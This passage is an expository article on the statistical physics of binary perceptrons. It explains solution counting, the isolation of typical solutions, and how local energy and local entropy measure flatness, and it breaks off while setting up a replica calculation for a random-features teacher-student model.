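# Flat and sharp solutions in overparameterised perceptrons: measuring them with local energy and the Franz-Parisi free entropy

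## Perceptrons, their solutions and the question of flatness

A perceptron is one of the simplest artificial neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt introduced it in 1958 as a model of a single neuron. It multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the sum. Training a perceptron means searching for weights that give the right answer on every example in a training set, and usually many different sets of weights do.

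These settings can differ in flatness, which the training error alone does not measure. A small change to the weights leaves the error at or near zero if the solution is flat, but brings errors back if it is sharp. The distinction matters in deep learning, where gradient-based training of large networks tends to end in flat regions. Many of those networks are also overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. Nobody can count the solutions of such a network, but physicists and mathematicians can count those of a perceptron whose weights take only two values. Much of what they know about flat and sharp solutions comes from this model.

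### The model and its vocabulary

The binary perceptron, which mathematicians often call the Ising perceptron, has N weights, each equal to +1 or −1. Its training set contains P patterns, each a list ξ of N random numbers with a label y that is either +1 or −1. In the basic version, called the storage problem, a coin toss decides each label, so there is no rule to discover and the only question is whether the network can memorise the labels. In the teacher-student version, a second perceptron supplies the labels, so the trained network can also be tested on new patterns.

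For a given pattern, the stability is

Δ = (y/√N) × (w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂ + … + w_Nξ_N),

the signed distance of the output from the decision threshold. It is positive when the perceptron classifies the pattern correctly, and the factor 1/√N keeps it of order one however large the network is. A solution is a setting of the weights that makes all P stabilities positive. One can ask for more by choosing a margin κ and requiring every stability to be at least κ. A larger margin lets the inputs carry more noise before any label changes, but exponentially fewer solutions meet it, as Malatesta (2025), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, shows.

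The ratio α = P/N is the constraint density, the number of patterns per weight. Its inverse 1/α is the degree of overparameterisation.

Three weights are enough to see how these definitions work. Let pattern A be (+1, +1, +1) with label +1, and pattern B be (−1, +1, +1) with label −1. There are eight possible settings of the weights:

| Weights | Stability of A | Stability of B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
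| + + + | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1 |
| + + − | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| + − + | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| + − − | −0.58 | 1.73 | 1 |
| − + + | 0.58 | −1.73 | 1 |
| − + − | −0.58 | −0.58 | 2 |
| − − + | −0.58 | −0.58 | 2 |
| − − − | −1.73 | 0.58 | 1 |

Two weight settings are solutions, at a constraint density of 2/3. Their overlap, which is the dot product of the two weight vectors divided by N, is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. The distance between them is d = (1 − overlap)/2 = 2/3, which for binary weights is the fraction of weights that differ. Two unrelated weight vectors in a large network are about 1/2 apart.

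Flipping any single weight of either solution produces at least one error, so neither has another solution next to it. In a large network, a solution is called "isolated" only if reaching any other solution requires flipping at least some positive fraction of the weights. If that fraction is 1 per cent and N is a million, one has to flip at least 10,000 specific weights to reach the nearest other solution.

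### Counting the solutions

Any fixed setting of the weights matches a random label half the time. Each new pattern therefore rules out half of the remaining settings on average, and of the 2^N possible settings, an average of 2^(N−P) classify all P patterns correctly. Above α = 1 this average goes to zero, so solutions almost never exist. Information theory gives the same limit, since N binary weights cannot store more than N random yes-or-no labels.

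The number of solutions is exponential in N, so it is easier to work with the entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by N. With no patterns, the entropy is ln 2, about 0.69. In the three-weight example, it is (ln 2)/3, about 0.23.

The entropy varies from one random training set to another, and theorists want its value for a typical one. Averaging the number of solutions does not give this value, because a few training sets with unusually many solutions can dominate the average. Suppose that 99 training sets in 100 allow a thousand solutions and the last one allows a billion. The average is about ten million, far from the typical thousand. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 1,150, which is much closer. Malatesta explains that the number of solutions behaves like a product of many random factors, so its logarithm behaves like a sum of many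 random terms, which is usually close to its average. In the binary perceptron, the average number of solutions is exponentially large for α between about 0.833 and 1, although almost every training set has none.

Elizabeth Gardner worked out how to do this averaging in 1987 and 1988, first for weights that vary continuously on the surface of a sphere. The fraction of the sphere that classifies every pattern correctly shrinks as patterns are added, and the capacity is the constraint density at which it reaches zero. To average the logarithm of this fraction, Gardner used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. One imagines n copies of the network with the same training set and averages the n-th power of the volume of solutions, which is much easier than averaging the logarithm. The result depends only on the overlaps between the copies. One then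 extends the formula from whole numbers n to the limit n → 0, which gives the average logarithm. For the sphere at zero margin, the capacity is α = 2, the value Thomas Cover had obtained in 1965 by a purely geometric count.

With binary weights, we count points instead of measuring an area. The 2^N possible settings are the corners of a hypercube inscribed in the sphere, and the solutions are the corners that fall in Gardner's region. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, used this picture for a quick estimate. If the region had no special relation to the corners, it would be down to about one corner when it covered about 1/2^N of the sphere, which by Gardner's formula happens at α ≈ 0.85.

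Their full calculation gives a slightly lower figure, α ≈ 0.833. The simplest version of the replica method assumes replica symmetry, meaning that any two sampled solutions have the same overlap. Under this assumption, the sampled solutions merge into a single point only at α = 4/π ≈ 1.27, which cannot be the capacity because it exceeds the limit of 1. The entropy falls to zero at α ≈ 0.833 and then turns negative, which is impossible for a count of solutions. Krauth and Mézard dropped the assumption of a single overlap and found that the capacity is the point where the entropy reaches zero. Two typical solutions still differ in about 22 per cent of their weights there, so solutions do not merge as α approaches the capacity.

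Mathematicians needed more than three decades to confirm the number. Kim and Roche, and independently Talagrand, showed in the late 1990s that the capacity is below 0.996. Ding and Sun proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that solutions exist up to the Krauth–Mézard value, provided that an explicit function has its maximum at zero. Altschuler and Tikhomirov lowered the upper bound to 0.847 in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024). That same year, Brice Huang's *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) proved an upper bound that matches the prediction, again subject to a numerical condition. Shmalo verified the outstanding conditions in 2026. Gong and Li's *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) therefore treats the capacity at zero margin as established.

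An entropy calculated this way describes typical solutions, the kind obtained by drawing uniformly at random from all solutions. In a large system, typical solutions have nearly the same bulk statistics, such as the distribution of their stabilities. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, reserve "atypical" for solutions that a uniform draw almost never returns. Atypical solutions can still be numerous. If a training set had e^(0.3N) solutions and e^(0.1N) of them shared some unusual property, then at N = 1,000 there would be e^100 unusual solutions, but the chance of drawing one would be e^(−200), or about 1 in 10^87, so an ordinary entropy calculation would miss them.

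### Why binary weights make the problem non-convex

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. On a sphere, the shorter arc between the points replaces the straight line. Convexity matters for search because a convex set of solutions is a single connected piece.

On the sphere, the solutions form a convex set whenever the required margin κ is zero or positive. The average of two solutions has stabilities of at least κ, because each is the mean of two numbers that are at least κ. The averaged vector is too short to lie on the sphere, and stretching it to the right length multiplies every stability by the same factor greater than one. This cannot reduce a non-negative stability, so the stretched vector is also a solution. The argument fails when κ is negative. For example, a stability of −0.4 satisfies a requirement of −0.5, but stretching the vector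 by a factor of two lowers the stability to −0.8, which does not. The spherical perceptron with negative margin is therefore a non-convex problem with continuous weights.

Binary weights make the problem non-convex at any margin. In the three-weight example, the midpoint between the two solutions is (1, 0, 0), which classifies both patterns correctly. A perceptron with continuous weights could move straight from one solution to the other through this point. But binary weights cannot be zero, and every route between the solutions that flips one weight at a time passes through settings that make errors. The two shortest routes pass through (+ + +) and (+ − −) respectively, each of which misclassifies one pattern.

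### A hard landscape and easy learning

Krauth and Mézard's 1989 replica calculation gave both a capacity and a description of how configurations group into clusters. In their solution, two members of the same cluster have an overlap of 1, and each cluster has vanishing entropy, meaning that the number of configurations in it does not grow exponentially with N. Krauth and Mézard described a "total freezing" of the system. According to Gong and Li, this analysis is the source of the prediction that typical solutions sit in tiny clusters, far from one another, at every constraint density below capacity.

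Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, call this the golf-course scenario, because the solutions are isolated and nothing nearby guides a search towards them. Exponentially many other settings of the weights misclassify a number of patterns proportional to N, yet no small change improves them, so they can trap an algorithm that works by local moves. Krauth and Mézard ended their paper with guarded optimism about finding a workable algorithm, but others were more pessimistic. Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, calculated that a typical solution differs from its nearest neighbouring solution in a positive fraction of the weights, and argued that the search time must therefore grow exponentially with N at any fixed constraint density.

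Deciding whether a binary perceptron can fit a given training set is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Random training sets also seemed hard. Braunstein and Zecchina's *Learning by message-passing in networks of discrete synapses* reports that, in the early 2000s, no known algorithm with less than exponential running time could store more than a logarithmic number of patterns exactly. For a million weights, that is a handful of patterns, compared with the 833,000 that are possible in theory.

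The same paper, published in 2006, reported an algorithm that did far better. It repeatedly estimates the fraction of solutions in which each weight equals +1, and gradually pushes every weight towards its more likely value until they all settle. Braunstein and Zecchina used it on networks of up to a million weights, at constraint densities fairly close to capacity. The running time grew roughly as N² log N, hardly more than the time needed to read the training set. Even a simpler version that handles one pattern at a time reached α ≈ 0.5. Several authors have also proved that efficient algorithms succeed at small constraint densities.

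The theory described solutions that should be nearly impossible to find, yet simple algorithms found solutions. Although much of the theory rests on the replica method, the isolation of typical solutions is now a theorem, which Gong and Li proved in October 2026 for every positive constraint density. The algorithms may instead find atypical solutions. Physicists have argued since 2015 that the isolated majority coexists with rare dense regions, where solutions are exponentially numerous out to large distances, and that efficient algorithms end up in these regions. Testing this explanation requires a way to tell whether a particular solution is isolated or lies in a dense region.

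### Why curvature cannot measure flatness here

Deep learning researchers often measure flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Where its eigenvalues are small, the loss curves only slightly nearby. The Hessian is undefined for the binary perceptron because the smallest possible change to the weights is flipping one of them between +1 and −1, and the loss, the number of misclassified patterns, changes only in whole steps.

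Even if the weights could vary continuously, the Hessian of the error count would not distinguish flat solutions from sharp ones. The number of errors stays constant until some stability crosses zero, so all the second derivatives vanish at every solution. In the three-weight example, shifting the weights (+1, +1, −1) by a few hundredths changes no answer, so the curvature is zero, yet flipping any one of them causes an error. A solution surrounded by exponentially many others would have the same Hessian. Replacing the error count with a smooth loss would restore some curvature, but the amount would depend on the loss chosen. Malatesta also notes that even where the Hessian is meaningful, its spectrum is difficult to study analytically.

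A usable measure of flatness has to describe what happens a finite distance from a solution, after a definite fraction of the weights has changed. With such a measure, one can ask how flat a given solution is and how the answer changes as the network gains weights while the training set stays the same size, so that α falls. In *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2022) calculated that sharp solutions remain the overwhelming majority even at very high levels of overparameterisation. This counts against the natural guess that enough extra weights make the problem effectively convex, with most solutions lying in wide, accessible regions.

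## Measuring flatness around one solution: local energy and local entropy

Local energy and local entropy both describe the weight settings at a chosen distance d from one solution. Local energy is the average training error of those settings. Local entropy is the logarithm of how many of them are solutions, divided by N.

We can calculate both local energy and local entropy by hand for the three-weight example. Flipping one weight of the solution (+ + −), so that d = 1/3, gives three settings, which make 2, 1 and 1 errors on the two patterns. The local energy is therefore 4/6, or 67 per cent, and none of the three is a solution. Flipping two weights (d = 2/3) gives settings with 1, 1 and 0 errors. The local energy falls to 33 per cent, and the single solution gives a local entropy of (ln 1)/3 = 0.

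### Measuring local energy

In a large network there are too many settings to try them all, but a random sample is enough to estimate an average. For binary weights, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a distance d and flip dN of the weights, picked at random.
2. Run the perturbed network on the whole training set and record the fraction of patterns it misclassifies.
3. Repeat with fresh random flips and average the results.
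4. Do the same at other distances to obtain a curve.

Continuous weights need a gentler perturbation. One multiplies each weight by 1 + ση, where η is drawn separately for each weight from a standard Gaussian and σ sets the noise strength. One then rescales the weight vector to its original length and measures how far it has moved. Baldassi and colleagues plot the average error against the average distance. With many weights, the overlap between old and new weights is close to 1/√(1 + σ²), so a noise strength of 0.2 corresponds to a distance of about 0.01.

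The measurement takes little compute, since each perturbation requires one pass through the training set. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020) averaged over 1,000 perturbations at each noise level in the deep-network experiments of *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima*. They also traced the whole curve, whereas an earlier large comparison of flatness measures used a single, arbitrarily chosen noise level.

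### What determines the local energy

For a perceptron, one can calculate the local energy from the stabilities alone. A stability Δ is a sum of N terms, each of size 1/√N when the inputs are +1 or −1, and flipping a weight reverses the sign of one term. If a fraction d of the weights, chosen at random, flips, the reversed terms originally contributed dΔ on average, so the new stability averages (1 − 2d)Δ. For large N, the new stability has a Gaussian distribution around this average, with a standard deviation of 2√(d(1 − d)).

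The pattern becomes an error if its new stability is negative. Averaging the probability of this over all the training patterns gives

δE(d) = ∫ P(Δ) H( (1 − 2d)Δ / (2√(d(1 − d))) ) dΔ.

Here P(Δ) is the distribution of the solution's stabilities across the training set, and H(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. The same formula holds for a perceptron with continuous weights and random inputs under the multiply-and-rescale procedure, because that noise has the same effect on the stabilities at a given overlap.

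The simplest case is a half-Gaussian. For any fixed weight vector, the stabilities of random patterns follow a standard Gaussian, and keeping only correctly classified patterns removes the negative half. The replica formula of Baldassi and colleagues reduces to this shape for typical solutions when the labels are random and there are very few patterns per weight. The old and new stabilities then behave like two Gaussian variables with correlation 1 − 2d, and the integral becomes

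δE(d) = arccos(1 − 2d)/π.

This error rate is about 6.4 per cent at d = 0.01 and 2 per cent at d = 0.001. In a network with a million weights and half a million patterns, flipping 1,000 weights would cause about 10,000 errors.

Suppose instead that every stability is at least 0.4. In the worst case, all of them equal 0.4, and the error is 2.4 per cent at d = 0.01 and about 10^−10 at d = 0.001. The same 1,000 flips would then almost certainly cause no errors. Margins of this size are possible at half a pattern per weight if the labels follow a rule. In one such model, Baldassi and colleagues calculated a maximum margin of about 0.85.

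The difference comes from patterns barely on the correct side of the threshold. At d = 0.001, the random part of the change in stability has a standard deviation of about 0.06. In the half-Gaussian case, only a tenth of the patterns have stabilities below 0.13, but they account for about 98 per cent of the errors. At small distances the local energy is close to 0.8 × P(0) × √d, where P(0) is the density of stabilities at the threshold. The square root rises steeply near zero, so a solution with many patterns near the threshold is sharp even if the rest have large stabilities. If the density is zero up to some margin, the curve starts almost perfectly flat.

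Baldassi and colleagues found that the distribution of stabilities in typical solutions peaks near zero, both in the replica calculation and in simulations of small networks. Earlier studies had found few small stabilities in solutions with high local entropy. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) similarly argues that in deep networks, the boundary between classes around a sharp minimum passes close to training points, so a slight change in the weights is enough to misclassify some of them.

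### Measuring local entropy

Estimating local entropy is harder because it requires a count. Suppose that flipping any dN weights always produced another solution. The number of solutions at distance d would then be the number of ways to choose dN weights out of N, which grows as e^(N h(d)), where

h(d) = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d).

The upper bound on the local entropy for binary weights is 0.325 at d = 0.1 and reaches its maximum, ln 2, at d = 1/2. A network of 1,000 weights has about e^322 settings at a distance of 0.1 from the solution, which is far too many to check. Random sampling does not help much either. If one setting in e^50 were a solution, the local entropy would be only 0.05 below the upper bound, but no feasible sample would contain a solution.

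In practice, researchers use Belief Propagation, an algorithm that estimates how many configurations satisfy a set of constraints without listing them. For each pair of weight and pattern, it stores two numbers. The first is the probability that the weight equals +1, based on all the other patterns. The second is how much more likely the pattern is to be classified correctly if the weight is +1 than if it is −1, given the current estimates for the remaining weights. The algorithm recalculates each set of numbers from the other until they stop changing. The final values give the fraction of solutions in which each weight is +1 and an estimate of the total number of solutions. Braunstein and Zecchina's learning algorithm builds on similar estimates.

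To count only solutions near a given one, one adds a bias towards it:

1. Choose a strength γ and multiply the contribution of each solution at distance d by e^(γN(1 − 2d)), so that nearby solutions count for more.
2. Run Belief Propagation until the numbers settle.
3. Read off the average distance d of the solutions that dominate this weighted total.
4. Take the logarithm of the total, divide it by N and subtract γ(1 − 2d). The result is the local entropy at that distance.
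5. Repeat with other values of γ to trace the curve.

For continuous weights, Pittorino and colleagues replace the bias with a Gaussian distribution centred on the solution and vary its width. They also report local entropy relative to its maximum, as the logarithm of the fraction of weight settings within distance d whose training error is no higher than the solution's. As d grows, this logarithm stays near zero around a flat solution and drops quickly around a sharp one.

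Belief Propagation is exact only when the connections between variables and constraints contain no loops. In a perceptron, every weight is connected to every pattern, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the network being large and the patterns being close to random. The algorithm also sometimes fails to converge. Around an isolated solution, strengthening the bias eventually makes the dominant distance jump straight to zero, because there are no solutions in between, so the entropy at the skipped distances can't be measured this way. Pittorino and colleagues describe extending the method to general deep architectures as an open problem, so for these networks they measured only the local energy.

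A softer version of local entropy, which can serve as a training objective, gives some credit to every weight setting with a low loss, even if it is not an exact solution. *Entropy-SGD* (2016) illustrates this with a loss landscape containing a narrow, deep valley and a wider, shallower one. Maximising local entropy over a large enough neighbourhood favours the wider valley, even though the ordinary loss is lower in the narrow one.

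### How the two measures are related

A rough argument connects them. After a random perturbation at distance d, a given pattern is still correct with probability 1 − δE(d) on average. If errors on different patterns were independent, all P patterns would survive with probability (1 − δE(d))^P. Multiplying by the number of settings at that distance, taking the logarithm and dividing by N gives the estimate

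local entropy ≈ h(d) + α ln(1 − δE(d)).

The table below applies it to two solutions at α = 0.5. The stabilities of one follow a half-Gaussian, and those of the other follow the part of a Gaussian above 0.4.

| Distance d | Ceiling h(d) | Local energy, half-Gaussian | Estimated local entropy | Local energy, cut off at 0.4 | Estimated local entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 20.5% | 0.210 | 11.8% | 0.262 |
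| 0.01 | 0.056 | 6.4% | 0.023 | 0.19% | 0.055 |
| 0.001 | 0.0079 | 2.0% | −0.0023 | about 10^−12 | 0.0079 |

In the half-Gaussian case, the estimate turns negative below d ≈ 0.002, meaning that the expected number of solutions is below one. As d shrinks, the ceiling falls roughly in proportion to d ln(1/d), while the loss from errors falls only as √d, so at short enough distances the loss always exceeds the ceiling. With a margin of 0.4, however, the estimate almost equals the ceiling at short distances.

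The independence assumption is exact if the weight vector is fixed first and the training set is then built from random patterns that it classifies correctly. These patterns have half-Gaussian stabilities, and for large N the formula gives the logarithm of the average number of other solutions at distance d. If this average shrinks exponentially with N, almost all such training sets have no other solution at that distance. But, as with the total number of solutions, a large average does not guarantee that a typical training set has any, which is why the Franz-Parisi calculation averages the logarithm of the number instead.

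For a particular trained network, the estimate can be wrong in either direction. The local energy depends only on the distribution of stabilities, but the number of nearby solutions also depends on which patterns fail together. If the same flips break many patterns at once, other flips break none, and there are more solutions than expected from the average error.

The two measures can rank solutions in opposite orders. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and 500 patterns. Around solution A, every perturbation of a given size causes exactly 5 errors. Around solution B, one perturbation of that size in a hundred causes no errors and the rest cause 10 each. A has the lower local energy, at 1 per cent against 1.98 per cent, but there are no other solutions at that distance from it. B's local entropy is only (ln 100)/1,000 ≈ 0.005 below the maximum possible at that distance. Pittorino and colleagues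 describe local entropy as measuring the size of the lowest valleys in a landscape, and local energy as measuring the landscape's average height. They expected the two measures to agree if the landscape is not too rough.

To test this, the researchers trained a committee machine, a network whose hidden units vote on the answer, to tell dresses from coats in 500 small images. The network had 784 inputs and 9 hidden units. They used ordinary gradient descent and two methods designed to seek high local entropy, with five set-ups in total and 50 random restarts for each. Ranking the set-ups by local entropy, as estimated with Belief Propagation, gave the same order as ranking them by local energy. The two measures also agreed when the researchers used only ordinary gradient descent and varied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This supports comparing training methods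 by local energy, which takes less computation, although a matching order among a few methods is weaker evidence than agreement on individual solutions. The researchers warn against comparing networks with different architectures, or minima whose training errors differ before any perturbation.

### Different weights, same function

Both measures depend on distances between weight settings. In networks with hidden units, these distances can be misleading, because very different weights can compute the same function.

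One cause is rescaling. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Dividing a unit's incoming weights by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 turns an input of 1 into an output of 6, as does a unit with weights of 0.2 and 30. Adding 0.1 to the incoming weight raises the output to 6.3 in the first version and to 9 in the second, so the second looks much sharper.

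Multiplicative noise avoids this problem. If the incoming and outgoing weights are (2, 3) in one version of the network and (0.2, 30) in the other, raising the incoming weight by 5 per cent changes their product from 6 to 6.3 in both. Pittorino and colleagues note that their local energy does not depend on the scale of the weights if the network's output does not. However, rescaling still affects the distance between networks, and these two versions are about 27 apart although they compute the same function. Pittorino and colleagues also note that binary weights avoid most of these ambiguities.

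The other cause is that the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, changes the network's position in weight space but not its function. A layer of nine units has 362,880 possible orders. In binary networks whose hidden units output only +1 or −1, reversing the sign of all the weights going into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged.

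The remedy is to put the networks into a standard form before comparing them. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, do this in two stages, each of which starts at the first layer and works upwards:

1. Normalise each network. Divide the incoming weights of every hidden unit by their length, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. Rescale the last layer as a whole, which does not affect which class gets the highest score.
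2. Align the second network with the first. In each hidden layer, find the reordering of units that makes the two sets of incoming weights as similar as possible, then apply it to the connections on both sides of the layer.

Binary networks skip the first stage. In the second, the matching ignores the sign of the similarity, and a unit's weights then change sign if that brings the networks closer. Efficient algorithms exist for the matching, but matching layer by layer does not guarantee the smallest possible distance between the two networks. It also ignores biases, the constant offsets. Two copies of the same network with shuffled units still match perfectly, except in rare cases.

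Omitting these steps can produce false conclusions. In one experiment, Pittorino and colleagues connected pairs of solutions by paths optimised to keep the training error low. Before they removed the symmetries, they found high-error barriers between sharp and flat solutions but none between pairs of sharp ones. The barriers disappeared once they put the networks in standard form.

A binary perceptron has no hidden units to rescale or reorder, so the count of differing weights needs no such correction.

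### The reparameterisation objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) make the best-known criticism of flatness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They argue that one can make almost any minimum look sharp without changing the function the network computes. Their first argument uses rescaling in ReLU networks, and they apply it to three common definitions of flatness.

The first definition is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. Rescaling stretches this region without limit, so the volume is infinite for every minimum and cannot be used to compare them. The second uses the Hessian. Multiplying the first layer by a small number a, and the next layer by 1/a, multiplies the curvature in the first layer's weights by 1/a², so a small enough a makes the largest eigenvalue as large as one likes. The third is the highest loss within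 a fixed radius of the minimum. If the first layer is shrunk until its norm is no more than this radius, the point where all its weights are zero lies within the radius. The network ignores its input there, so the highest loss is at least that of a network that gives the same output for every input.

Dinh and colleagues' second argument applies to any model. Weights are coordinates for describing a function, and one can choose other coordinates that stretch some regions and compress others. A suitable change of coordinates turns a flat minimum into a sharp one, or the reverse, without changing any prediction. They conclude that flatness has no meaning until one specifies the parameterisation.

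This also matters in practice. In experiments in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling the parameters during training caused a sudden spike in measured sharpness. Sharpness also fell as training continued after the network had fitted its data, even though the network's function and training error stayed the same.

A good answer to the rescaling argument is to use measures that rescaling doesn't affect. Normalisation and multiplicative noise both do this. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, instead modified existing measures so that reparameterisation no longer changes them. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treated all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point and defined flatness on the resulting space. Miyagawa proved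 that, under certain assumptions, a solution that is flat in this sense responds only weakly to small changes in its training inputs.

The second argument is harder to answer, because removing symmetries does not determine how to measure distance between different functions. Miyagawa's definition, for example, requires a choice of metric on the reduced space. Binary weights only partly avoid this problem, because one could in principle relabel the 2^N settings so that former neighbours were far apart, which would change the local entropy around every solution. Counting flipped weights is a practical choice, since many learning algorithms for binary networks change a few weights at a time. The distance then reflects how far an algorithm must move to reach a solution and which settings it passes through.

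## Setting up an overparameterised perceptron and counting its solutions

Measuring how local energy and local entropy change with overparameterisation requires a network that can gain weights while its task stays the same. The plain perceptron cannot do this because it has exactly one weight per input. Enlarging it from 1,000 weights to 2,000 means lengthening every pattern from 1,000 numbers to 2,000, so the bigger network trains on different data. In the teacher-student version, the teacher grows too, so the student must learn a rule with twice as many weights.

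Baldassi and colleagues place a fixed random layer between the inputs and the weights, so the number of weights can change without changing the size of the data or the rule.

### A teacher, random features and a student

Each input ξ is a list of D numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The teacher is a binary perceptron with D random weights, and it labels the input with the sign of the sum

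u = (t₁ξ₁ + t₂ξ₂ + … + t_Dξ_D)/√D,

where the t's are the teacher's weights. The student does not receive ξ itself. The random layer first turns it into N features, each of which is +1 or −1:

feature i = sign(z_i), where z_i = (F₁ᵢξ₁ + F₂ᵢξ₂ + … + F_Dᵢξ_D)/√D.

The numbers F are independent standard Gaussians, drawn once and never trained. The student is a perceptron with N binary weights that takes these features as its inputs. Its stabilities, margins and distances are defined as before, with features in place of inputs.

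Each feature is the output of a random perceptron generated independently of the teacher. With 201 inputs, the number used in many of Baldassi and colleagues' simulations, a typical feature matches the teacher's label about 48 or 52 per cent of the time. Learning consists of choosing a weight for each feature, either +1 to keep its sign or −1 to reverse it. The student then outputs the majority sign.

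Random features were already a standard tool. Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, traces them to work in 2006 and 2007 that used them to approximate kernel methods, which compare every pair of training examples, with less computation. A two-layer neural network whose first layer stays at its random starting values is also a random features model. If N is larger than D, the features are redundant, just as the thousands of pixels in a photograph of a digit vary in only a few independent ways.

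Three ratios describe the sizes:

- α = P/N, the constraint density, as before
- α_T = P/D, the number of patterns per teacher weight
- α_D = D/N, the number of inputs per student weight

The three ratios are related by α = α_T × α_D. To study overparameterisation, one holds α_T fixed, which fixes the learning problem, and increases N. For example, with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 patterns, α_T is 2. A student with 1,000 weights then has α = 2, and one with 4,000 weights has α = 0.5. N includes only the trainable weights, not the D × N numbers in the random layer. The theory describes the limit in which N, P and D all grow while the ratios stay constant.

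With the random layer, the student may also have no solution. In the plain teacher-student version, the teacher's weights always classify every pattern correctly. According to Zecchina and Perrupato, these weights are the only solution above 1.25 patterns per weight. In the random-features model, the teacher's weights apply to inputs that the student does not receive, so the student cannot copy them. If it has too few features, no setting of its weights fits the data.

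### Replacing the features with signal and noise

The features are hard to handle directly because they are all nonlinear functions of the same D inputs. The remedy is to split each one into a part proportional to z_i and a remainder:

feature i = μ₁z_i + remainder.

The best coefficient μ₁ is the average of z × sign(z), which is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The remainder has variance μ⋆² = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36. If z_i is 0.5, for instance, the feature is 1, the sum of a linear part of 0.40 and a remainder of 0.60. If z_i is 2, the feature is still 1, but the linear part is 1.60 and the remainder is −0.60.

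The input determines the remainder completely, so it is not really random. But the remainders of different features are almost uncorrelated. With 1,000 inputs, the z's of two features typically have a correlation of about 0.03, while the correlation between their remainders is only about 1 in 100,000. When the student adds up thousands of features, the remainders behave like independent Gaussian noise, and one can replace each feature with

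μ₁z_i + μ⋆η_i,

where the η's are independent standard Gaussians. This replacement is known as Gaussian equivalence. It also works for other functions in place of the sign, with different values of μ₁ and μ⋆. A purely linear function has no noise at all.

Substituting this into the student's weighted sum λ gives

λ ≈ μ₁(s₁ξ₁ + s₂ξ₂ + … + s_Dξ_D)/√D + noise of variance μ⋆²,

where s_k = (F_k₁w₁ + F_k₂w₂ + … + F_kNw_N)/√N. The D numbers s_k are the student's "projected weights". They are its effective weights on the original inputs, so one can compare them directly with the teacher's weights even though the two networks have different sizes.

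Mathematicians have proved Gaussian equivalence for many training problems, though not for counting the solutions of this model. Loureiro calls it a principle rather than a theorem because the existing proofs make different assumptions. *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020), by Hu and Lu, states it as a conjecture, and they proved it for strongly convex problems. Saeed and Montanari extended the result to non-convex problems in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2022). They showed that the lowest achievable training loss depends only on the means and covariances of the features, provided that the loss changes gradually and the weights are spread over many features. The second condition excludes, for example, a weight vector concentrated on a single input of +1 or −1, because the weighted sum then takes only two values and is far from Gaussian.

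Binary weights are all the same size, so they cannot concentrate in this way. But the number of errors changes in whole steps, and a theorem about the lowest loss does not give the number of weight settings that reach it. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) describes later proofs for the free energy at positive temperature, which resembles the entropy but also partly counts settings that make some errors. The count of exact solutions still relies on the physicists' calculation and its agreement with simulations.

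The equivalence also depends on how the numbers of patterns and features grow with the number of inputs. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied random features when both numbers grow as the square of the number of inputs. They found that the equivalence then fails if the labels depend on a single direction in input space, as this teacher's labels do, and either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic. Conclusions from the proportional model may therefore not carry over to networks with far more features and patterns than inputs.

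### Averaging over training sets

Let Z be the number of weight settings whose stabilities are all at least κ. Baldassi and colleagues use Gardner's replica method to calculate the entropy φ, which is the average of ln Z divided by N.

The calculation starts with n students that have separate weights but share the same training set and random layer. Z^n is the number of ways to choose their weights so that every student is a solution. Whether all the students fit a given pattern depends on only n + 1 numbers: the teacher's sum u and the students' sums λ₁ to λₙ. Gaussian equivalence makes these numbers jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their covariances determine the probability that all the students fit the pattern. The patterns are independent, so the probability that all the students fit the whole training set is this probability raised to the power P.

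The covariances depend on the students' weights only through a few overlaps, known as order parameters. Under replica symmetry, every student has the same values, and so does every pair of students. This leaves four numbers:

- q is the overlap between the weights of two sampled solutions.
- p is the overlap between their projected weights.
- p_d is the average squared size of one solution's projected weights.
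- r is the overlap between a solution's projected weights and the teacher's weights.

The plain perceptron with random labels needs only q. The other three are needed here because two students can have very different weights and still apply similar rules to the original inputs.

The teacher's sum has variance 1, and its covariance with a student's sum is M = μ₁r. Two students' sums have covariance Q = μ⋆²q + μ₁²p, and each student's sum has variance Q_d = μ⋆² + μ₁²p_d. Two solutions have similar noise when their individual weights agree, and similar signals when their projected weights agree.

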